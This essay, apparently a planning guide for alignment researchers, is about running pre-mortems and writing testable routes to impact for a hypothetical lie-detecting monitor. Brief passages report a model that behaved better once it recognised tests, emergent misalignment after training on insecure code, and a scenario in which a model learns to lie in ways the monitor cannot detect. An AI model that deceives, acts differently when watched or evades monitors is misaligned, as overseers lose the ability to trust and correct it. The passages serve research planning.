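Some of this may be less of a bias than it sounds. People who predict the winner of a basketball series don't control the games, so "the star player got hurt" is a good reason to be wrong. The researchers stress the comparison with people who imagined success. If those people gave themselves too much credit, as people tend to, that would widen the gap even if the pre-mortem group were fairly honest. Blaming outside events is harder to defend for anagrams and health goals, where effort matters.

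When a project's route to impact fails, outside causes are often the correct explanation. The monitor went unused because companies did not want it, and the researchers don't control the companies. But some descriptions of the same refusal are more useful than others. Researchers can't do anything about "companies don't care about safety", but "we never asked an engineer how much delay they could accept" may explain the refusal equally well, and they can act on it by calling an engineer.

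The game developers mostly blamed their own work, so people don't always look for excuses. It isn't clear why the two results differ. The developers worked in teams and were planning something they largely controlled, while most of Gandhi and colleagues' participants were making predictions about sport played by other people. The no-change premise could well lead a research team to make excuses, because it rules out failed experiments as an explanation and leaves mostly other people's decisions. Whoever runs the exercise has to word the instructions with this in mind.

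### Lower confidence

The most consistent finding is that pre-mortems make people less confident. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu epidemic. The five conditions were a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique, and a control. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either list did. Confidence rose again when the students went on to think of solutions, and it rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem.

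Keysor and colleagues asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department saying that there might have been a security breach and that they had five days to change their password or lose network access. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely (the pre-mortem), another imagined that it had succeeded completely (a "promortem"), and a control group did a filler task. Confidence fell most after the pre-mortem, a large effect by psychology's usual standards (d = 0.81, p = .024), and only the pre-mortem group differed from the control group.

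In a second experiment with 43 students, people who did the pre-mortem as a group lost no more confidence than people who did it alone. So a researcher can apparently get this effect without a team, although 43 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure led to "better idea generation", but their results do not support this because they measured only confidence and understanding. They leave the study of reasons and solutions to future work.

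Gandhi and colleagues also found that the pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Veinott is an author of three of these studies, one of them with Klein, so the same result from a separate group of researchers strengthens the evidence.

It is less clear that lower confidence is an improvement. You can only tell that someone was overconfident if you know how things turned out. The students who rated the flu plan had no outcome to compare their ratings with, so their ratings can't show that the exercise reduced *over*confidence, although people often describe these studies that way. If the plan was sound, those who did the pre-mortem may have ended up further from the truth.

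The rise in confidence afterwards is also a little worrying. A team that lists twelve reasons why no company will use its monitor, and writes a solution such as "talk to companies early" next to each, may feel that it has dealt with the problem even though it hasn't yet acted on any of the solutions.

### Explaining a failure makes it seem likelier

The fall in confidence may have a less flattering cause, known as explanation bias. When people explain an imagined event, they come to think it more likely to happen, even though they know it was made up. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews nearly twenty years of research on this bias.

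In the original experiment, by Lee Ross and colleagues in 1977, people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Those who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to do it, although they knew the event was hypothetical. Other researchers found the same effect with elections, sporting events and people's own futures. For example, participants who explained why they might succeed at an anagram task then thought success more likely. In one study the effect was still there a week later.

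Hirt and Markman describe two accounts of why this happens. The first is that people judge how likely something is by how easily arguments for it come to mind, and they have just spent several minutes producing arguments for one side. The second, proposed by the psychologist Derek Koehler, is that people who explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true and view all the evidence on that assumption. They notice how well the evidence fits that outcome but don't ask whether it would fit a different one just as well.

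A pre-mortem is a task of this kind, with failure as the outcome to explain. Explanation bias alone could therefore lower a team's confidence, however good or bad its reasons were, so the confidence results don't prove that the exercise works. The bias could also do harm. For example, researchers asked to explain why nobody used their monitor could talk themselves out of a good project.

Most teams, however, have already done the opposite exercise of explaining an imagined success. To get funding, the monitor's developers had to write a persuasive account of how their project would succeed. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, point out that people plan for success and so tend to picture mostly the good possibilities. The students with the password problem were probably already imagining success, which may be why being asked to imagine it made no detectable difference.

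If so, the pre-mortem may correct a bias instead of creating one. Earlier researchers had found that explaining the opposite outcome reduces explanation bias. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman found that explaining any other outcome also reduced the bias as long as that outcome seemed plausible, because people then considered further possibilities that nobody had asked them about.

This gives some support to the no-change premise. It is much easier to picture a monitor that works, gets a few citations and changes nothing than one that fails spectacularly. The same reasoning suggests that a team already gloomy about its prospects should also explain another outcome, such as one where no company adopts the monitor voluntarily but a regulator asks for it two years later. If the team can explain several outcomes equally well, it has at least learned that the one it expected was less certain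 than it felt.

### Better results

Only one of these experiments clearly shows people doing a task better after a pre-mortem. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on a single idea less often and made significantly fewer errors. Because every team used both methods, the result can't be due to better cadets ending up in one group. The course took no longer overall, so extra time doesn't explain the result.

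Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) tried the pre-mortem in a semester-long study of 187 undergraduates in six classes, and the students also seem to have benefited. Dickinson reports that students got better at seeing things from their teammates' point of view, and that the teams took action to improve their results. This evidence is more indirect, because it doesn't show that the results improved.

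In other experiments, pre-mortems made people less confident but often did not lead them to act. Gandhi and colleagues gave participants a chance to improve their predictions or performance, in three of the four tasks with money at stake, and found that those who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take it than those who had not.

The game developers are the more instructive case. They named excessive complexity as a reason their games might fail, and most of the teams wrote down solutions, but few then revised their plans to make the game simpler, which surprised Roose and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, so teams without a pre-mortem might have simplified their games even less. Still, it shows that a team can identify a problem and write down a remedy without applying it.

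Related research on deadlines has found similar results. In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people asked to plan a task backwards from the last step predicted later finish times than others did. In the one experiment that tracked when people actually finished, the later predictions were also more accurate. But Wiese and colleagues note that planning exercises in earlier studies had changed people's predictions more than their actual finish times.

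For a route to impact, a better prediction is useful even if it doesn't change how the project goes. The monitor's developers have not started yet, so if they get a more accurate estimate from the exercise of whether any company will run their tool, and the estimate is low, they can spend the year on something else. The cadets didn't have that choice because they had to complete the course whatever they thought of their plan.

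### From field challenges to research that takes years

These experiments involved shorter timescales than alignment research. The cadets learned how good their plan was almost at once, the students had five imaginary days to change a password, and the game developers had a year. The monitor's developers might wait two years to learn that nobody uses it, and much longer to learn whether it would have mattered.

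The exercise may not work equally well at that distance. Wiese and colleagues cite research in which breaking a task into smaller steps, another common remedy for optimistic predictions, was less effective for tasks in the distant future. They also report mixed results for asking people directly about obstacles, and suggest that people who want a task to go well may dismiss what they don't like to hear. A pre-mortem makes the failure harder to dismiss because participants have to take it as given, but they can still dismiss it once the exercise is over.

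The participants' knowledge probably matters more than how long they have to wait. The people on the torpedo teams had spent years on military projects, so they had plenty of past problems to draw on. The students with the password problem used that email system themselves. Alignment researchers know a great deal about experiments but often very little about how a company decides what to put into a product. Telling them that the project failed can't give them that knowledge, but they will still come up with reasons, and explanation bias will make those reasons feel convincing.

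The monitor's success also depends on people outside the research team. The cadets carried out their own plan, so once they noticed a mistake, they had little more to do to avoid it. A research team that correctly foresees a company's refusal still has to persuade the company or find another user. No experimenter in these studies told participants that their plan had worked perfectly and nobody cared, so the no-change premise has not been tested directly.

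A direct test would be hard to run. Suppose outsiders take up 20% of alignment projects and a pre-mortem would raise this to 30%, a large gain for an afternoon's work. To have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need roughly 290 projects with the exercise and 290 without it, and would then have to wait several years for the results. A funder could much more easily assign the exercise at random to half of its new grants and check after a month which teams had changed their plans or spoken to a prospective user.

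## Writing the route down so that it can be tested

A team can explain why its route to impact failed only if the route was specific enough to fail. "This will help developers detect deception" is too vague. If no company ever runs the team's monitor, the researchers can go on believing that one will, and if a single engineer downloads the code, they can believe it has already helped.

Published theories of change can be just as loose. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a one-sentence theory of change for a research agenda that occupies the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. Under this theory, they will apply interpretability skills to concrete problems and build tools such as probes, which read a model's internal activity much as the monitor does, and these tools will have an "immediate, measurable impact on real-world safety issues". It's unfair to expect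 much detail from one sentence about so many people's work, but a reader couldn't learn from it who would use a probe, or when to conclude that nobody will.

### Links that can fail

A testable link has an actor, an action, a date and an assumption. The actor should be somebody the team could email and who could say no, such as the engineer who runs the safety tests at a particular company, rather than "developers". The action should be something the team could see that this person hadn't done, which rules out verbs like "inform" and "enable". The link needs a date because otherwise it can't fail, since the action could always happen later. The assumption is the team's reason to expect this person to take this step.

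Suppose the monitor project starts in January 2027 and its developers choose one AI company as the first user. In a real plan they would write down the company's name. The vague sentence then becomes:

| Who | Does what | By when | Assuming that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four researchers | Publish the monitor and show that it catches 95% of planted lies | December 2027 | Planted lies look like the lies a model tells unprompted |
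| An engineer on the company's safety team | Runs the monitor on the company's own model and reports the result to a manager | April 2028 | The engineer has two weeks to spare, and the monitor still works on a much larger model |
| The manager responsible for the model | Switches the monitor on for every answer | October 2028 | The company can live with the extra cost and delay |
| The safety team | Confirms a serious lie that its other checks missed | April 2029 | The model tells such lies, and the other checks miss them |
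| The executive who approves releases | Holds the model back or has it retrained | June 2029 | The company would rather lose time than sell a model that lies |

The original sentence covered only the fourth row. It left out the two people who have to agree before the monitor can detect anything and the person who has to act afterwards.

Five links are enough here. Weiss needed fifteen steps for job training, and a team could split the engineer's two weeks into ten more links, but a long table is tedious to attack. A reasonable rule is to start a new link whenever a different person has to make a decision. The team can estimate a probability for each link and multiply them later.

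The first assumption is about the research itself, and it could easily be wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains how it now chooses projects, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". This detector would score very well on the benchmark but miss strategic deception.

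That team makes "detect deception" concrete in its own way. It starts from a broad aim, catching an AI that schemes against people, and picks a nearer goal, detecting deception in future systems. Then it looks for a task that researchers can try today, such as catching models that lie about having faked tests. This is a good discipline for research, but none of the steps requires anyone outside the project to act. The omission probably matters less inside an AI company. The DeepMind team studied records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, and the model's safety report discussed some of the team's findings, whereas four researchers elsewhere have no such report to contribute to.

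The monitor also has possible indirect routes. A vague version of one would be "this will lay the groundwork for better lie detectors". Written out, it might be:

| Who | Does what | By when | Assuming that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four researchers | Release their 5,000 planted lies, with labels | December 2027 | Other groups need such a collection and can't easily make one |
| A rival group with its own lie detector | Tests it on this collection instead of its own examples | June 2028 | The group trusts the labels |
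| The rival group | Drops its design for one that scores better | December 2028 | Designs that catch more planted lies also catch more real ones |
| The engineer at the company | Runs the rival group's new design on the company's model | June 2029 | The new design works well enough to be worth two weeks |

From there the route needs the same manager and executive as before. Many indirect routes only add people who must act before those two do, so a team that chooses an indirect route because the direct one looks hard may still face the same difficulty. A route through regulation can be different, because a legal requirement changes what the manager is willing to pay for.

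The indirect table also needs a note on what would have happened without the collection of lies. The rival group might have found the flaw in its design anyway through its own tests, say six months later. In that case the collection led to the flaw being found six months sooner, and the team should record that next to the third link.

### What counts as a change

Even with names and dates, people can disagree about whether a link held. The engineer might run the monitor for one afternoon, find it interesting and never open it again. The team should therefore decide before it starts what it will accept as evidence of uptake.

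The test for the monitor might be that, by the end of 2029, a company that employs none of the four researchers has run the monitor for at least three months on a model it sells. The company would also need to have reported this publicly, or somebody there would need to have confirmed in writing which decision the monitor's flags affected. Downloads, citations and invitations to speak wouldn't count. Some companies publish documents in which such use could appear. Anthropic, for example, includes an alignment assessment in the system card, the long report that accompanies a new model.

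An audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the word "decision" belongs in the test. Google DeepMind uses the audit as its main example of useful interpretability work. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This changed what the people assessing the model knew, but DeepMind doesn't report that anyone then made a different decision about the model. The audit is therefore clear evidence that the work was used, but only suggestive evidence that it changed a decision.

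FutureSearch had to settle these matters for the 18 proposals in its August 2026 forecasts. Its question, whether a named outsider would take a costly and documented step, ran to the end of 2028 and covered only work produced after 1 August 2026. If a member of Congress cites *AI 2027*, the best-known report from the AI Futures Project, that does nothing for the AI Futures Project's score. FutureSearch then wrote a specific version of the question for each proposal:

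| Proposal | What would count as uptake | Chance if this donor gives nothing | Chance if this donor gives the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | 21% | 31% ($1.96 million) |
| GPAI Policy Lab | One recognised outside body uses, extends, pilots or formally cites its method for proving how a developer trained a model | 11% | 27% ($2.47 million) |
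| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | 12% | 21% ($2.9 million) |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 26% ($50,000) |
| ControlAI, a campaign group | Its public statements list 250 members of the European Parliament or of G7 parliaments outside the US | 39% | 70% ($1 million) |

Other donors may step in, so the third column doesn't show what would happen if a project went unfunded. The rows also aren't comparable with one another. AI Safety Camp and Transluce both gain ten percentage points, and the camp costs about a fortieth as much, but it is much harder to get into an official evaluation at an AI company than into another researcher's project.

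The estimate depends heavily on how strict the test is. According to FutureSearch, many AI companies and government institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but they rarely name the tools in official documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 mentioned one of them, Docent, but no flagship system card from Anthropic or OpenAI has mentioned Transluce's tools since. FutureSearch expects a donation to help mainly by paying for work on disclosure standards, which would turn private use into public records. Much of the ten-point gain would therefore come from companies writing down what they already do. A donor who wants AI companies to examine their models better could reasonably think that 21% is far too low and that the extra ten points are worth little.

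Loosening the test also has a drawback, because private use is easy to exaggerate. ControlAI claims more than 125 supporters in the UK Parliament and more than 30 in Canada. FutureSearch counted only sitting members whom ControlAI lists individually and found a total of between 120 and 130. Written confirmation from a named user seems a fair compromise for a small team. It is stronger evidence than a claim on the team's own website, and it doesn't depend on whether a company publishes what it uses.

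The percentages deserve less trust than the questions. They come from an AI forecaster that FutureSearch sells, which researched the proposals on the web without contacting any applicant. FutureSearch also gave three of the questions to an ordinary Claude agent. The agent's estimate for Transluce without the donation was close, at 25%. For ControlAI it was 55% instead of 39%, partly because the agent accepted ControlAI's own count. For the GPAI Policy Lab it was 28% instead of 11%, and there the agent had found that the European Union had just begun enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI, which could create demand for the lab's work. FutureSearch's forecaster had missed this. Since two forecasters can differ by 17 points on the same question, a donor shouldn't put much weight on a ten-point gain. Still, writing such a question takes a team little effort and is a good way to find out whether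 everyone on the team means the same thing by impact.

### Posts, papers and citations

Most research groups measure things that are easier to count. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes an unusually open attempt to choose projects this way. Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, planned to mentor students in MARS, a research training programme in Cambridge, and had nine project proposals in three groups. On Manifold, a prediction-market website, it asked the public to bet on how each project would turn out if chosen. Geodesic then took the proposal with the best forecast in each group and cancelled the bets on the rest.

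Traders forecast five outcomes, and Geodesic averaged them:

- a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- at least 150 upvotes, if there is a post
- a paper online within nine months
- acceptance at one of three leading machine-learning conferences, if there is a paper
- at least ten citations within a year, if there is a paper

The monitor could achieve all five. Its developers might write a popular post, get the paper accepted at NeurIPS, and within a year see fifteen other papers mention it in their related work sections. Everyone involved so far would be a researcher, and none of them would have given up anything more than the second it takes to upvote a post or the time it takes to add a reference. A citation can start an indirect route if the people citing the paper have changed what they are building, but a count of ten doesn't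 distinguish them from people who needed a reference for the claim that models sometimes lie.

Geodesic claimed only that these measures suited MARS, not that they were the best. That is fair, since the programme exists partly to train people, and a student with a conference paper is more likely to get a research job. The measures are also more practical than uptake because they can be settled within about two years, and traders have little reason to bet on whether a company will use something in 2029.

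One reader worried that such markets would encourage people to game the forum's votes. Geodesic replied that it was using upvotes to choose between ideas and that nobody on the projects gained anything extra from them. The reply addresses only cheating, and upvotes can mislead even when nobody cheats. A project on a fashionable puzzle will attract more upvotes than one that saves a company's safety team a week of work, so traders who forecast upvotes perfectly will pick the puzzle. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* argues that prediction markets are only as good as their criteria, and gives the example of a market on war with Venezuela that counts an attack on any ship that has left the country.

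### Whether it will work and whether that would help

Proposals tend not to separate whether a project will succeed from whether success would help. Both are in doubt for the GPAI Policy Lab. Its method needs cryptographic proofs that nobody has shown to work at the scale of training a large model. Even if they work, they may need so much computing power that few people adopt them, and the prototypes would arrive with little time left for a government or company to act before the end of 2028. FutureSearch's 27% combines all these doubts, so a donor can't tell from it whether the lab most needs a better cryptographer or someone with contacts at a standards body.

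It is better to write down two numbers, the chance of technical success and the chance of uptake if the project succeeds. A monitor with chances of 90% and 5% is a worse choice than a technically riskier design with chances of 30% and 40%, because its combined chance of working and being used is 4.5% rather than 12%. Researchers who look only at the chance of technical success will choose the monitor, and so will mentors who want their students to finish something.

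Conditional probabilities can also mislead if people combine them carelessly. A commenter on Geodesic's markets gave an invented example. Project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and any paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. The average of the three probabilities is 60% for A and 73% for B, so Geodesic would choose B, even though A is twice as likely to end with an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed this, and said it had kept the simple average because people could work it out at a glance and such cases were unlikely.

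The DeepMind interpretability team learned the same lesson after more work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Researchers usually score this method by how closely the parts add up to the original activity. They found designs that improved the score, but the team couldn't say what a lower error would let anyone do when it was still well above zero. The team learned more from trying the method on actual tasks, where the results were often disappointing. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

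Google DeepMind now recommends asking whether success at any given task would convince you that you were closer to the goal. The same question applies to each row of the monitor's table. For example, would the engineer be more likely to try the monitor if it caught 99% of planted lies? If not, spending the autumn on the last four points of accuracy is a poor use of time.

### Research that can't name its users

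A monitor has an obvious purpose, so its developers should know who might want it. Exploratory research has a less obvious purpose, and some people think that demanding a route to impact would ruin it. The computer scientists Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), argue that society has become obsessed with objectives, including in how it funds science. They had run Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary, and the best pictures were almost never what their makers had been aiming for. Stanley explains in an episode of the Night Science podcast, *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley*, that the steps that lead to a breakthrough rarely look like progress towards it, so people who pursue the goal directly can miss them. He also complained to the University of Central Florida that a culture of accountability makes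 people afraid to support work if they don't know where it will end up, and a table with names and dates is an example of that culture.

Defenders of curiosity-driven research point to famous successes. *The Paradox of Progress* (Khanduja, 2024) cites Katalin Karikó. Funders repeatedly rejected her mRNA research, and she faced demotion in 1995, long before mRNA vaccines. A critic of the DeepMind team's approach asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. These examples can't show how often curiosity-driven research succeeds, because people rarely write about the projects that failed.

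A smaller requirement might avoid the objection. An exploratory project could skip the table and state only what the researchers would learn and who would decide differently as a result. One project supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the helpful character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They then found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character, and could test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's account suggests that the project might have made no progress if they had begun with such a test. But they could have met the smaller requirement on the first day by writing that they would learn whether the character has an identifiable basis inside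 the model, and that the people who train chatbots to resist manipulation would care about the answer.

Even this would not have worked for some other discoveries. Jan Betley describes one in *Finding emergent misalignment*. In late 2024 Betley's team was studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training, mainly in order to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. One low-priority leftover experiment was to train a model to write insecure code and ask whether it knew that it did so. OpenAI's automatic checks initially rejected the training data, so Betley cleaned it until it passed. Betley then asked the trained model how well it was aligned with human values, for no reason that Betley can now recall. The model rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. Further questions produced a clearly misaligned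 answer about humans and AIs, so training on insecure code had made the model worse in ways unrelated to code.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. It would probably have missed the effect with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, and the final wording of the question that revealed the effect gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Owain Evans, also on the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted the result.

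If a funder had asked the team beforehand whose decisions the study would change, a sensible answer would have been people who check models for backdoors. That answer would have justified the original study, which won a spotlight at a major conference, but it would have missed the study's most important consequence. In a follow-up experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* that the damage did not occur if the training prompt asked for insecure code for educational purposes. *Inoculation prompting* cites this result as closely related to its own technique, in which developers request bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked. Anthropic has since begun using that technique to train Claude. Other researchers might have thought of the technique anyway, but nobody could have written down this chain of events in September 2024.

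So meeting the modest demand doesn't show what an exploratory project will be useful for. The demand is also too easy to meet, since an answer like "We will learn how models represent goals, and other researchers will choose better projects" could describe much of the field. An answer is informative only if the team can name a result that would make a particular person stop their current work or switch to something else, and at the beginning the team often can't.

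The demand works better a little later in a project. Once Betley's team had its strange result, it could have taken an afternoon to list several people who needed to know. DeepMind's team lets its researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then expects them to find a task that would confirm what they think they have learned. It suggests holding this review with somebody from outside the project. The review would also be a natural time to write the first links. Lindsey's team is more relaxed about deadlines, but it also examines new models before almost anyone else, so it is more likely to find something by chance.

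The timing doesn't solve the funder's problem, because a funder has to choose before anyone has found anything. If it compares all proposals by their named users, exploratory ones will lose every time, even one as promising as Karikó's. The World Economic Forum's *Should research always have clear objectives?* (2014) suggests that agencies set aside a small share of their money, say 20%, for research that isn't tied to specific goals. The figure is arbitrary, but a separate budget at least spares exploratory researchers from inventing a user. The monitor's developers shouldn't apply for this money, since they already know whom they want to persuade.

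## Running the pre-mortem on a project assumed to have worked

The monitor's developers now have a table of links and a test of uptake, so they can hold a pre-mortem on something definite. The session takes about an hour and follows Klein's steps, except that the leader announces a different kind of failure and the group spends the longest part of the session rewriting its reasons.

| Minutes | What happens |
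|---|---|
| 0–5 | The leader goes through the table of links, which everyone has read beforehand |
| 5–12 | The leader reads out the premise, and everyone writes down reasons alone |
| 12–27 | Each person in turn reads out one new reason, and somebody writes it where all can see |
| 27–47 | The group rewrites the reasons that blame other people |
| 47–60 | The group picks the two or three reasons that worry it most, and each person writes down something to do about them |

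The leader should read the premise from a sheet of paper, because it is tempting to soften it. For the monitor it could be:

> It is December 2029. Our monitor works. We published the paper two years ago, and two other groups have repeated our results. No AI company, regulator or researcher has decided anything differently because of our work. You have five minutes. Write down, on your own, every reason you can think of why nothing changed. Say who was supposed to act and what they did instead. Include the reasons you would rather not say aloud.

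Before the group shares its reasons, the leader says:

> Read out one reason that nobody has given yet. Please don't argue with anyone else's.

During the rewriting, the leader asks about each reason:

> What did we choose that made this likely? What could we have found out before we started?

And at the end:

> Write down one thing you will do differently this month because of what you have heard.

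### What the premise rules out

The usual scripts describe a catastrophe. In *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout based on Klein's 2003 book, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster" after which the team members no longer speak to each other. A project whose monitor went unused would look nothing like that. The paper might have won a prize, and the four researchers might be happily applying for their next grant, so the leader should describe a project that went well.

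Each statement in the premise rules out an easy answer. The monitor works and other groups have repeated the results, so the team can't blame a failed experiment or doubts about the findings. It can't count citations as impact either, because no one decided anything differently. The remaining explanations concern the later rows of the table, where an engineer, a manager and an executive each had to do something.

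The leader will sometimes have to decide what "works" covers. If someone writes that the monitor failed on the company's much larger model, that reason should stand, because the team only set out to catch planted lies in the models it tested. The step from those models to the company's own is one of the links in the route to impact. "We never got above 70%" contradicts the premise that the project worked, so the leader can put it on a separate sheet for later.

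Health researchers have used similar premises. In *Developing a single-session strategy for the implementation of take-home naloxone*, pharmacists started from the problem "Provision of naloxone is not occurring". Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, so the problem was getting it to patients. But the organisers immediately asked how to get pharmacists to stock it, which invites people to suggest remedies before working out the cause.

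*Promises and pitfalls in implementation science from the perspective of US-based researchers* (Beidas, Dorsey and colleagues, 2022) is a closer precedent. Ten researchers held a pre-mortem on their own field, which studies how to get proven treatments into routine use. The first of their six themes was an imagined future in which the field had failed to improve the population's health. They attributed this partly to judging researchers by papers and grants, which don't measure effects on health. Another theme was a mismatch with their partners' timelines, because a clinic's circumstances may have changed by the time a study ends.

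### Three premises, held apart

The same project can fail in its research, work and change nothing, or work and do harm. Each premise draws out different reasons:

| Premise | A reason it might bring out | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| The research failed | The models rarely lied on request, so the team never collected its 5,000 examples | Try to collect 100 before hiring anyone |
| It worked and changed nothing | The manager first heard of the monitor when the engineer asked to switch it on, and said no | Show the manager a rough version by the summer |
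| It worked and did harm | A company trained its model until the monitor stopped raising flags, and the model learned to lie in ways the monitor can't detect | Give the monitor only to safety teams that agree not to train against it |

"The project failed" is too loose a premise, and even a narrower premise can be too loose. In *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)*, five intended users imagined that a set of strategies had failed, either because people didn't use them or because people used them and they had no effect. Someone who finds one of these failures easier to picture can list causes only for that one and overlook the other.

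People also influence each other's ideas once they start sharing them. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* lists fixation, where people get stuck on one kind of idea, among the possible causes of groups' poor results. A vivid story about a company misusing the monitor could easily set everyone thinking about misuse, and a story about a manager who said no would seem dull by comparison.

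The team should still compare the lists afterwards, because the remedies can conflict. The obvious way to get more people to use the monitor is to release it to everyone with good instructions, but restricting it is the obvious way to prevent companies from training against it. A team with only one of the lists may solve one problem and make the other worse.

A large group could save time by splitting up. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, suggests having half the team explain a disaster and the other half a success. With four researchers, that would leave two people per premise, so separate sessions on different days seem better. Klein now teaches a similar variation, the "Double-Barreled" pre-mortem, which is listed in the course outline in ShadowBox's *The Power of Pre-mortems* and weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction.

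A team with only one hour should use the no-change premise, because it will have to think about failed research and harm anyway when it fills out application forms.

### When to hold it and whom to invite

The best time to run the pre-mortem is after the team has written its table and before it applies for money. Until the table is written, there is no route to impact to criticize. If the team waits until after it applies, it will have told a funder that companies want the monitor, and it will be embarrassing to discover that they don't. Before applying, the team can also still easily change which models it will test or how much delay the monitor can add.

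The four researchers should invite at least one likely user. Health services do this routinely, and one version, in which people write their reasons instead of speaking them, is called a "brainwriting premortem". *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, by Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, describes one for a nursing programme at five US veterans' facilities, held partly to get early involvement from the people who would receive the programme. In *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, participants saw a draft procedure for helping patients stop smoking and imagined that it had failed at their own clinic. The monitor's developers could likewise ask an engineer to imagine that nobody at the engineer's own company used the monitor. The engineer would then have to think about particular colleagues, whereas anyone who reads the news could explain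 why companies in general didn't use it.

Having a user in the room can make everyone more polite, though. The engineer may not want to disappoint four hopeful people, who may not want to list their plan's weaknesses in front of someone they hope to persuade. Someone who recently left such a job is a good compromise, because they know how these decisions get made and aren't a potential user, although there may be things they can't talk about. Funders and anyone who will later grade the project should not attend.

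If nobody who does this kind of work can spare an hour for a meeting, that is some reason to doubt the plan, which assumes that one of them will spend two weeks on the monitor in 2028. It isn't conclusive, because people turn down meetings with strangers for many reasons.

### Writing, speaking and stopping

Everyone writes down their ideas before anyone talks, mainly because taking turns to talk is slow. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* reports that four people brainstorming aloud together produce only about half as many ideas as four people working separately. Much of the loss seems to come from waiting for a turn, since *Exposure to Ideas* describes an experiment in which groups whose members could speak at any time did as well as people working alone.

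People also keep quiet when they shouldn't. McDermott attended a class in 2022 where Klein gave the audience time to review the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, but when Klein asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. The audience had spotted several things that could have made the class harder to follow. McDermott had noticed some oddities too, but assumed Klein had a reason for them. Junior researchers probably often make the same assumption about their supervisors' plans.

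The published guides allow two or three minutes for writing. Five minutes seems better here, because participants have to imagine decisions by people they may never have met, and the first few reasons will be the obvious ones. Nobody appears to have tested the difference. A remote team can use the arrangement in *ISAC Match*, where each person wrote in a separate tab of a shared spreadsheet, then read the other tabs and added any new ideas.

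Klein has the project manager read first. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a technology company's project leader did the same to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. Because the others have already written their lists, the leader's line of thought can't influence what is on them, but it can influence which reasons people dare to read out. "Companies are busy" will get more answers of the same sort, while "I picked lie detection because I already had the code" makes it much easier for someone else to admit something. If the others depend on the leader for a job or a reference, even this may not be enough, and then someone should collect unsigned lists and read them aloud.

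Guides also differ on how long to continue. Klein and the weather service go round until nobody has any reasons left, while the technology company stopped after three rounds. Three rounds is reasonable for six people, since it gives up to 18 reasons at a little under a minute each. One round would be too few, because people are likely to start with their safest reason. After the third round, the leader can ask whether anyone has a reason they would be sorry to leave out, and collect the sheets so that the rest aren't lost.

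McKinsey Quarterly also reports team members competing to raise the most worrying problem. This is better than silence, but competition favours dramatic reasons for failure, and most research probably goes unused for boring ones. At the technology company, the biggest problems were getting resources and senior approval, and overcoming people's reluctance to learn a new system.

### Working alone

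If you work alone, you can use an exercise called *Murphyjitsu*. You write out a plan in concrete steps, imagine a message from the future saying that it failed, and notice how surprised you are. If you aren't shocked, you explain what went wrong and choose one action that would have prevented it. Then you imagine that the plan failed anyway, and repeat the process until another failure would shock you. The guide reports strong anecdotal support for the technique but no formal research on it as a whole.

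That stopping rule doesn't suit a route to impact. FutureSearch gave even well-known groups fairly low chances of uptake, so a researcher who would be astonished to see a monitor go unused is probably overconfident. It makes more sense to stop when there are no low-effort ways left to improve the odds.

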